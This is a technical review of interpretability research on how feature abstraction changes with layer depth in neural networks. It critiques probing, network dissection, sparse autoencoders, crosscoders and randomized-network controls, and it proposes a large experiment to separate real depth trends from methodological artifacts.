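A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a layer contains information about some property of the text by predicting that property from the layer's activations. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used probes on BERT, an older Google language model. Information about parts of speech appeared in the earliest layers, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order in newer language models, with probes for simple tasks reaching their best accuracy in earlier layers than probes for difficult ones.

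These results support a trend in complexity, but a probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random labels.

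Control tasks can change the ranking of layers. In ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate at the first layer but considerably more selective at the second. Early layers preserve the identity of words especially well, so probes can more easily memorize a label for each word there. Without a control task, this memorization would make simple word-level properties seem to peak too early.

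Probe settings can also affect layers unequally. Many probes use logistic regression with a penalty of α times the squared size of the weights. If activations are c times larger at a late layer than at an early one, weights that are c times smaller make the same predictions, so a constant α acts as if it were c² times weaker at the late layer. The same is true of a constant λ under an L0 penalty. The weaker penalty helps late layers if α was too strong, and hurts them if the probe has too few examples and overfits. Rescaling the activations or tuning α separately at each layer avoids the problem.

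Reporting only the best layer creates a different artifact. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is the same at every layer from 5 to 24 for one feature, and at every layer from 20 to 24 for another. Measurement noise then determines which of those layers scores highest, so the best layer would average 14.5 for the first feature and 22 for the second. These averages differ by only 7.5 layers, although the features first become available 15 layers apart. Gurnee and colleagues used each model's best layer to compare model sizes, which is reasonable, but those summaries can't show where in the network a feature appears.

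High accuracy doesn't prove that the selected neurons represent the feature either. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons separated text with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. Yet in the passage that activated each neuron most strongly, the neuron almost never fired on the target phrase. Transcoder latents fired on it in 75.6% of cases.

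In Ye and colleagues' sparse probing tests at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a randomly initialized baseline reached an accuracy of 0.798, compared with 0.827 for the trained network's neurons. A trend in raw accuracy across layers could therefore mostly reflect how much information about the input survives, with or without learning.

### Concept detectors in image classifiers

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions that activate each unit with regions that people had labeled with concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the two regions' overlap, divided by their combined area, was greater than 0.04. Early layers mostly had detectors for colors and textures, while detectors for objects and their parts became common in later layers.

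The method treats a unit as active only on the top 0.5% of its activations. This threshold rules out overall scale as a cause of the trend, because multiplying all of a layer's activations by a constant leaves the same regions active. It also gives every unit the same firing frequency, so the method can't detect a trend in sparsity. And it excludes any concept that covers more than 12.5% of the labeled area, because even a unit that fires only on that concept would have an overlap below the 0.04 cutoff (0.5/12.5 = 0.04).

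The list of concepts favors later layers. It includes hundreds of objects but only 11 colors and 47 textures, and it has no concept for an edge at a particular angle, so many early units that respond to one clear feature would not count as detectors. Early units also respond to only a small patch of the image, which makes it hard for them to cover a whole object. The shift from textures to objects is therefore more convincing than any rise in the total number of detectors.

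### Agreement and conflict with dictionary results

The findings agree most on how features relate to tokens. Geva and colleagues found that neurons in upper layers depended less on the last word and were more strongly linked to the next word. Liu and Deng found both changes in SAE latents for Llama-3.1-8B. The lookup table provides further evidence of the first change, from a third network. These studies used different units and measures, so no single SAE setting could have produced the shared pattern, but the design of transformers might account for part of it.

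Probing results are also consistent with the longer latent descriptions that Boggust and colleagues found in late layers, although the two methods measure different kinds of complexity. Probes test whether a property is available at a given layer, while a description states what a single latent responds to.

Results from neurons and dictionaries don't support a general rule that late layers are sparser. T5 is densest at both ends, and many neurons in OPT's early layers never fire. The closest match to that rule is in Wild and Anderson's model, where the neurons in use fire on fewer tokens in the last two layers.

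The clearest conflict is over monosemanticity. Neuron explanation scores fall with depth in GPT-2 XL, while Paulo and colleagues' scores for SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B start low and then stay flat. The networks and scoring methods differ, but both trends could occur in the same network. If late layers pack more features into each neuron, neurons will become harder to explain with depth even if the features themselves do not. But Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest more crowding in early layers, so crowding can't reconcile all the findings unless its trend with depth differs between networks. A direct test would score neurons and latents from the same layers of one network with the same method.

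## Randomized networks and dictionaries shared across layers

Measuring neurons doesn't depend on dictionary settings, but neurons often mix features. Researchers can instead keep the dictionary and either train SAEs with identical settings on a network with random weights, or train one dictionary on many layers at once so that its settings can't differ between layers.

### Trained and randomized Pythia models

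In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomized-network test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1B model and every fourth layer of the 6.9B model. Every SAE used k = 32 and had 64 latents for each dimension of the stream, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest.

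They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights inside the network | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
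| Step 0 | The model's own starting values | The model's own starting values |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

In the noise control, a word has no consistent vector, so explanations based on the text should fail.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used a version of Llama 3.1 70B both to write the explanations and to take the fuzzing test. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

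In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network and its three randomized versions had largely overlapping scores across layers, while the control stayed near chance. On most reconstruction measures, the trained and randomized networks were also closer to each other than to the control. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The samples were too small to detect subtle differences between the networks. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 100 latents has a standard error of 0.015, so two networks could differ by about 0.04 at a given layer by chance. Even so, a fuzzing profile that looks the same in a random network is poor evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

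Interpretability scores can also stay high when part of the dictionary, rather than the network, is randomized. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 for SAEs with partly random parameters, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On synthetic data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Why random networks have explainable latents

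Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure already present in their input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the directions, but the same few entries of z stay active. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find the same sparse pattern as one trained on x. A real network also has nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments, random MLPs made some inputs look even sparser.

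The simplest such pattern is the identity of the current token. A random network still turns each token into a fairly consistent vector, so the SAE can dedicate a latent to it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest SAEs have about five latents per token and the smallest have fewer than one. This may be one reason the randomized versions of the smallest model scored lower.

Sampled latents fit this account. For example, one latent at layer 20 of a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B activated most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its written explanation left out this pattern and instead described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

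### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the randomized networks to have simpler latents even where the scores were similar. To check, they took the passages that activated each latent most strongly and calculated p_t, the share of the latent's total activation that fell on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight color words has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy therefore measures how abstract a latent is in the sense of how little it depends on specific input tokens.

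In the trained networks, average entropy rose with depth. In the randomized networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth. In the noise control, entropy was high at every layer.

The studies of description length and of neurons left open whether a transformer's design makes late latents depend less on the current token even without training. The randomized Pythia models help to answer this, because in them attention's mixing of context wasn't enough to raise entropy with depth.

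### What follows from the flat profile

The argument that SAE settings didn't create the rise has four premises:

- Within each model size, the SAEs had the same k, width and amount of training data at every layer and in every version of the network.
- Entropy rose with depth in the trained network.
- Entropy didn't rise with depth in the randomized networks.
- If the settings alone could produce a rise, they would have produced one in the randomized networks too.

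It follows that the settings alone didn't cause the rise. The first three premises describe what Heap and colleagues did and found. The last premise is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out settings that create a rise only in combination with something that training changes.

The choice of k is the most plausible example. Suppose a randomized network represents little more than the current token and its position, so 32 latents are enough at every layer, while the number of active features in the trained network grows from 30 in the first layer to 200 in the last. With k fixed at 32, the late SAEs would leave out most of the active features, and their latents would mix parts of several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that the right L0 is around 200 at some layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, so 32 could well be too low for parts of Pythia.

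Mixed latents have high entropy: one that combines eight unrelated words has the same entropy, 2.1, as the latent for eight colors. The noise control is the extreme case, with high entropy and almost nothing to explain. In layer 12 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, one sampled latent activated most strongly on parts of "JDK6", an unreadable symbol and pieces of a file path, and its explanation described punctuation and grammatical elements. Such a latent raises the average entropy whether or not it represents anything abstract.

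The fuzzing scores are some evidence that late latents in the trained network are not mostly incoherent mixtures. If they were, their scores should have fallen toward those of the control, but the scores stayed close to those of the randomized networks. The latents could still be mixtures of two or three concepts, since an explanation that lists several meanings can also score well. Heap and colleagues plot entropy against fuzzing score for individual latents. A more direct check would be to plot entropy against depth for only the latents that pass a stricter test, such as intruder detection.

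Using only top-activating passages is another weakness, as it was for description length, because a latent's strongest activations can fall on fewer distinct words than its weaker ones. This could hide part of the rise or create one, depending on how unevenly latents respond at each layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the tokens at every position where a latent is active. That includes weak activations, which may be noisier, so reporting both versions at each layer would be useful.

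Training length could also affect layers unequally. Heap and colleagues trained their main SAEs on 100 million tokens, or about 380 tokens per latent for Pythia-6.9B, compared with about 15,000 per latent for the widest Gemma Scope SAEs. If late layers of a trained network are harder to learn, their SAEs may have been further from convergence when training stopped. A subset of runs with a billion tokens gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

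Activation scale is probably not the cause. TopK selection doesn't depend on overall scale, and scale seems to grow in the randomized networks too. Among the few latents sampled from Pythia-6.9B with randomized weights and embeddings, the strongest activation was about 3 at layer 0, 22 at layer 4 and 80 at layer 20.

### Did the robustness runs test the rise?

Heap and colleagues varied the settings in Pythia-160M, using 16 to 128 times as many latents as dimensions and a k of 16 or 32, and report that their results were robust. However, they describe these runs as covering standard evaluation metrics, which they elsewhere contrast with entropy. The runs therefore support the claim that trained and randomized networks get similar scores, but probably don't test whether the rise in entropy persists when the settings change.

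The range of k would also be too narrow to test for mixing if the right L0 is near 200, because 16 and 32 are both far too low. An informative sweep would go up to several hundred. If mixing caused the rise, entropy in the late layers should fall toward that of the early layers as k approaches the right value. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds, but only for Pythia-70M.

### One dictionary for every layer

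*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024) trained a single SAE on residual stream vectors from all layers of a network. Each layer's vector was a separate training example with no layer label. All layers share the same dictionary, k and training run, and each latent has the same direction at every layer. Researchers can therefore record the layers at which each latent is active without matching latents between dictionaries.

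Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each latent spreads across layers by calculating the variance of the layer number, with each layer weighted by the latent's activation there. They averaged this variance over latents and divided it by the variance for all latents together. The ratio would be 0% if each latent were active at only one layer, and 100% if all latents had the same distribution over layers. It was between 54% and 88%, and broadly increased with model size.

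On a single token, though, latents were much more localized. The variance for one latent on one token averaged only about 1–10% of that latent's variance over all tokens. A latent is therefore often active at only one layer for a given token, but that layer varies by token. For example, a latent for surnames might become active early for "Johnson" and later for "Baker", which can also be an occupation. A feature may therefore not have one characteristic depth, and a depth profile would average over such cases.

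The trend with model size depends on how researchers measure spread.

| Measure of how widely latents spread | In larger Pythia models | In wider dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | Broadly rises | Rises |
| Entropy of activation over layers | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Share of layers with activity above a threshold | No consistent rise | Falls |

The measures can disagree because variance depends on the distance between layers. A latent equally active at layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25, while one equally active at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of 0.67, even though it is active at more layers.

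Neighboring layers also have more similar activations in larger models, so some of the increase may come from the residual stream carrying the same vector forward. Lawson and colleagues tried to account for changes in representation by first applying a "tuned lens", a learned linear map that translates each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's. They expected this to make latents span more layers, but the variance ratio fell to about 37–41%.

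These results show where latents are active, but not whether the latents active in late layers are more abstract. Researchers could test that with the same dictionaries by calculating each latent's token entropy separately at every layer where it is active. If a single latent's entropy rose with depth, differences between dictionaries couldn't be the cause.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder also shares latents between layers, but it gives each latent a separate direction at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe the basic version. The encoder adds up contributions from all layers to get one activation per latent, and the decoder uses that activation to reconstruct every layer:

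f = ReLU(Σ over layers ℓ of W_enc(ℓ) · a(ℓ) + b_enc)

â(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ) · f + b_dec(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) is the activation vector at layer ℓ. The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its decoder directions, so the penalty is larger when a latent writes to more layers.

A multi-layer SAE treats features at different layers as the same if they share a direction, while a crosscoder does so if they share a pattern of activity over the text. If a feature's direction changes with depth, a multi-layer SAE may need several latents to represent it, and a crosscoder may need only one.

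Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all 18 layers of a language model and plotted the length of each latent's decoder direction at every layer. Most latents peaked at one layer and faded in the layers before and after it, often gradually, and many remained substantial across most or all layers. Their directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the latent stayed strong.

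This drift affects studies that match latents from separately trained SAEs by direction. A feature can persist even when its direction changes too much to be matched, so a fall in the match rate with depth could reflect faster drift instead of a change in which features the network represents.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and the output that the block adds to it. The latents that appeared only in the output often seemed more abstract than the latents that fed into them. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while its inputs responded to particular words of this kind in particular contexts. This is direct, though anecdotal, evidence that a single block can combine specific features into a broader one. Balcells and colleagues' GPT-2 example showed the opposite change, from a general latent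 for "special" to a narrower one.

A basic crosscoder is less useful for measuring sparsity or abstraction at each layer. Each latent has one activation for the whole network, so L0 is the same at every layer unless researchers also account for how strongly each latent writes to each layer. The encoder reads all layers at once, so a latent that writes mainly to layer 2 can use information that the network computes only at layer 15. This could make the latent look less dependent on the current token than layer 2 is. Lindsey and colleagues also tested versions in which each latent reads one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. These versions prevent latents from using information from later layers, but they let early latents help reconstruct later layers, as in Cross-Layer TopK.

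### Sharing within groups of layers

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, grouped layers by the angle between their activation vectors and trained one SAE per group, a compromise between one SAE per layer and one for the whole network. They gave the last layer its own SAE because its reconstruction error followed a different pattern. They trained the SAEs on three Pythia models, with a k of 128 and 16 times as many latents as activation dimensions.

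The paper's preferred grouping divided the layers of Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B into 6, 9 and 6 groups, respectively. Training took 43–54% less compute than training a separate SAE for each layer, and detection and fuzzing scores changed little. Within a group, latents usually peaked at one layer but remained active at its neighbors. Peaks were sharper in late groups than in early ones, where latents were active more evenly across layers.

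Part of that depth trend could come from the grouping. In Pythia-1B, the first three groups have two, three and four layers, and the last three have two each. Latents in a larger group can spread over more layers. A fair comparison would use groups of equal size or correct for the spread each group allows.

Grouping also gave layers unequal shares of a dictionary, because Ghilardi and colleagues used the same settings for each SAE regardless of how many layers it covered. In Pythia-160M, the third layer was in a group by itself, so it had all 12,288 latents and a billion training activations. The other grouped layers shared dictionaries of that size, and each layer got about half as many activations.

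### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Residualized SAEs take the opposite approach to sharing. Instead of using one latent for information that persists across layers, they remove the predictable part before training. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, selected several layers and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each one to the next. They then trained the later SAE only on the remainder:

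r = h(later) − [A · h(earlier) + c]

Here h is the residual stream vector, and A and c are the parameters of the fitted map. An SAE trained this way should show what is new at a layer instead of what the stream has carried forward.

In both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the earlier layer predicted a large share of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, that share fell as the layers got farther apart. Residualized SAEs had decoder directions that were less similar to each other, which suggests less duplication within their dictionaries.

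In Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs explained 78.0–86.4% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82.3–90.2% for ordinary SAEs. But when four layers were replaced with their reconstructions and every SAE received clean activations, residualized SAEs damaged the model's predictions less. When each SAE instead received the output of earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did less damage at low k and residualized SAEs did less at high k. A layer's low FVU may therefore be due largely to information that arrived from earlier layers.

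In tests of individual latents, the residualized latents did better on sparse probing, mostly better on targeted ablation, and often worse on ablation to remove spurious correlations. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that both ablation tests are unreliable at their usual settings, so the sparse probing result deserves more weight.

Poduval and colleagues don't report how abstraction changes with depth. Their method could help researchers find out, but its results aren't automatically comparable across layers. The first selected layer has no predecessor, so its SAE trains on nearly ordinary activations. The method also rescales every remainder to the same average size. Suppose two layers each start with a variance of 1, and the map explains 90% of it at one and 60% at the other. Rescaling would multiply the remainders by about 3.2 and 1.6. Equal amounts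 of noise would become twice as large at the more predictable layer, which might make its latents look less interpretable.

### How sharing creates a trend of its own

A shared dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so using more of them for one layer can leave fewer for the others. Training that minimizes ordinary squared error favors layers with large activations. If activations are four times larger at a late layer than at an early one, the same relative improvement reduces the loss 16 times as much at the late layer.

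For a rough estimate, suppose each latent serves only one of two layers and a layer's FVU falls with the square root of its number of latents. The best way to divide the dictionary between the layers then depends on what training minimizes and how hard each layer is to reconstruct.

| Error minimized | Difference between the layers | Share of latents for the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Late activations are four times larger | 86% |
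| FVU | Late activations are four times larger | 50% |
| FVU | Late activations are four times larger, and FVU is twice as high for the same number of latents | 61% |

In the first row, the late layer gets about six times as many latents, so its features will probably split more finely and look more specific. Minimizing FVU removes the effect of differences in scale between layers, but not of differences in difficulty. Adjusting the weights again could give each layer an equal share, but the harder layer might then have too few latents. No choice is neutral, so studies should report how much of the dictionary each layer uses.

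Lawson and colleagues and Ghilardi and colleagues trained on FVU for this reason, and Lindsey and colleagues normalized each layer so that all layers contributed comparably to the loss. But activation scale can still affect training through an extra loss term. Lawson and colleagues used ordinary squared error for the extra loss that encourages dead latents to become useful. In Pythia-70M, reconstruction at the last layer got worse as the share of dead latents rose, and they attribute this link to the larger activations there. Ghilardi and colleagues normalized the extra loss as well.

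Layers that are similar to each other have another advantage. If eight of twelve layers have nearly the same activations, one latent can reduce the error at all eight. A latent that helps only the first layer competes with it, even if every layer is weighted equally in the loss. The most distinctive layers may therefore get the fewest specialized latents. Those layers are often at the ends of the network, where many depth trends are strongest.

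### The decisive experiment

None of these designs is enough on its own. A decisive experiment would train separate SAEs at every layer, vary their settings widely, and repeat everything on randomized networks. Pythia-160M would be a practical starting point because it has only 12 layers.

The experiment could use six values of L0 (16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512) and four dictionary widths, from 12,288 to 98,304 latents. It should include at least three sets of activations:

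- those of the trained network
- those of a re-randomized network
- those of the re-randomized network after a linear transformation gives them the trained network's mean and covariance at each layer

The transformed activations would test whether a fixed k interacts with these basic statistics of trained activations, but they wouldn't reproduce some other changes caused by training, such as changes in the number of active features per token.

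Several seeds are necessary because the latents that change from seed to seed may be less abstract than those that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, mainly at layer 7, and estimated how often each latent reappeared, which averaged about 75%. Latents that almost never reappeared tended to respond to a narrower range of tokens. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

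A change in the share of stable latents could therefore look like a change in abstraction. Suppose stable latents have an average entropy of 2 and unstable ones 1 at every layer. If the unstable share falls from 40% in an early layer to 10% in a late one, the overall average rises from 1.6 to 1.9 even though neither group's average has changed. Researchers should report the trend for stable latents separately. They should also score each SAE more than once, since Chanin found more noise between repeated evaluations than researchers had assumed.

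Researchers should hide each latent's layer, network and setting from the people or language model scoring it. They should sample the latents at random, shuffle them, and record how many each filter removes. Token entropy needs no judge, so researchers can calculate it for every latent that fires often enough. Intruder detection would help separate latents with one broad meaning from those with several unrelated ones.

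For every combination of L0 and width, researchers would calculate how steeply the measure rises with depth, then subtract the slope for the randomized network. They should report the results as a surface over L0 and width rather than a single curve against depth, with error bars that reflect the differences between seeds. The shape of the surface would help distinguish several explanations.

| Trained network | Randomized network | Most likely explanation |
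|---|---|---|
| Rises at every setting | Flat at every setting | Something that training changes, and not a particular choice of L0 or width |
| Rises at every setting | Rises equally at every setting | The transformer's design or a fault common to all SAEs |
| Rises only at low L0 | Flat at every setting | Mixing in late layers, where L0 is too low |
| Changes direction as width grows | Flat at every setting | Different amounts of feature splitting |

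The full grid would need 864 SAEs, and four more seeds at one central setting would add 144, making 1,008 SAEs, or 84 sets of 12. According to Lawson and colleagues, a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute to train as a full set of single-layer SAEs, and most of theirs took 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The experiment might therefore take 42 to 84 days on one card, or less than two weeks on eight, not counting the time for scoring.

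Researchers have already done parts of it:

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and randomized networks at many layers | Heap and colleagues | A test of the entropy trend over a wide range of L0 |
| L0 sweeps | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, at a few layers | Most layers, and randomized networks |
| More than one width at every layer | Boggust and colleagues, with two widths in Gemma 2 2B | Matched L0, and randomized networks |
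| Several seeds | Gerasimov and colleagues, mainly at one layer of GPT-2 | A comparison across depth |
| Blinded scoring | Ye and colleagues, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B | A comparison across depth |

None of these studies combines all the parts or reports how a depth trend varies jointly with L0 and width. A first step may not require new training, because Heap and colleagues have already trained SAEs for Pythia-160M at four widths and two values of k. If they still have those SAEs, calculating token entropy for each would show whether the rise depends on width, though testing L0 would still require larger values of k.
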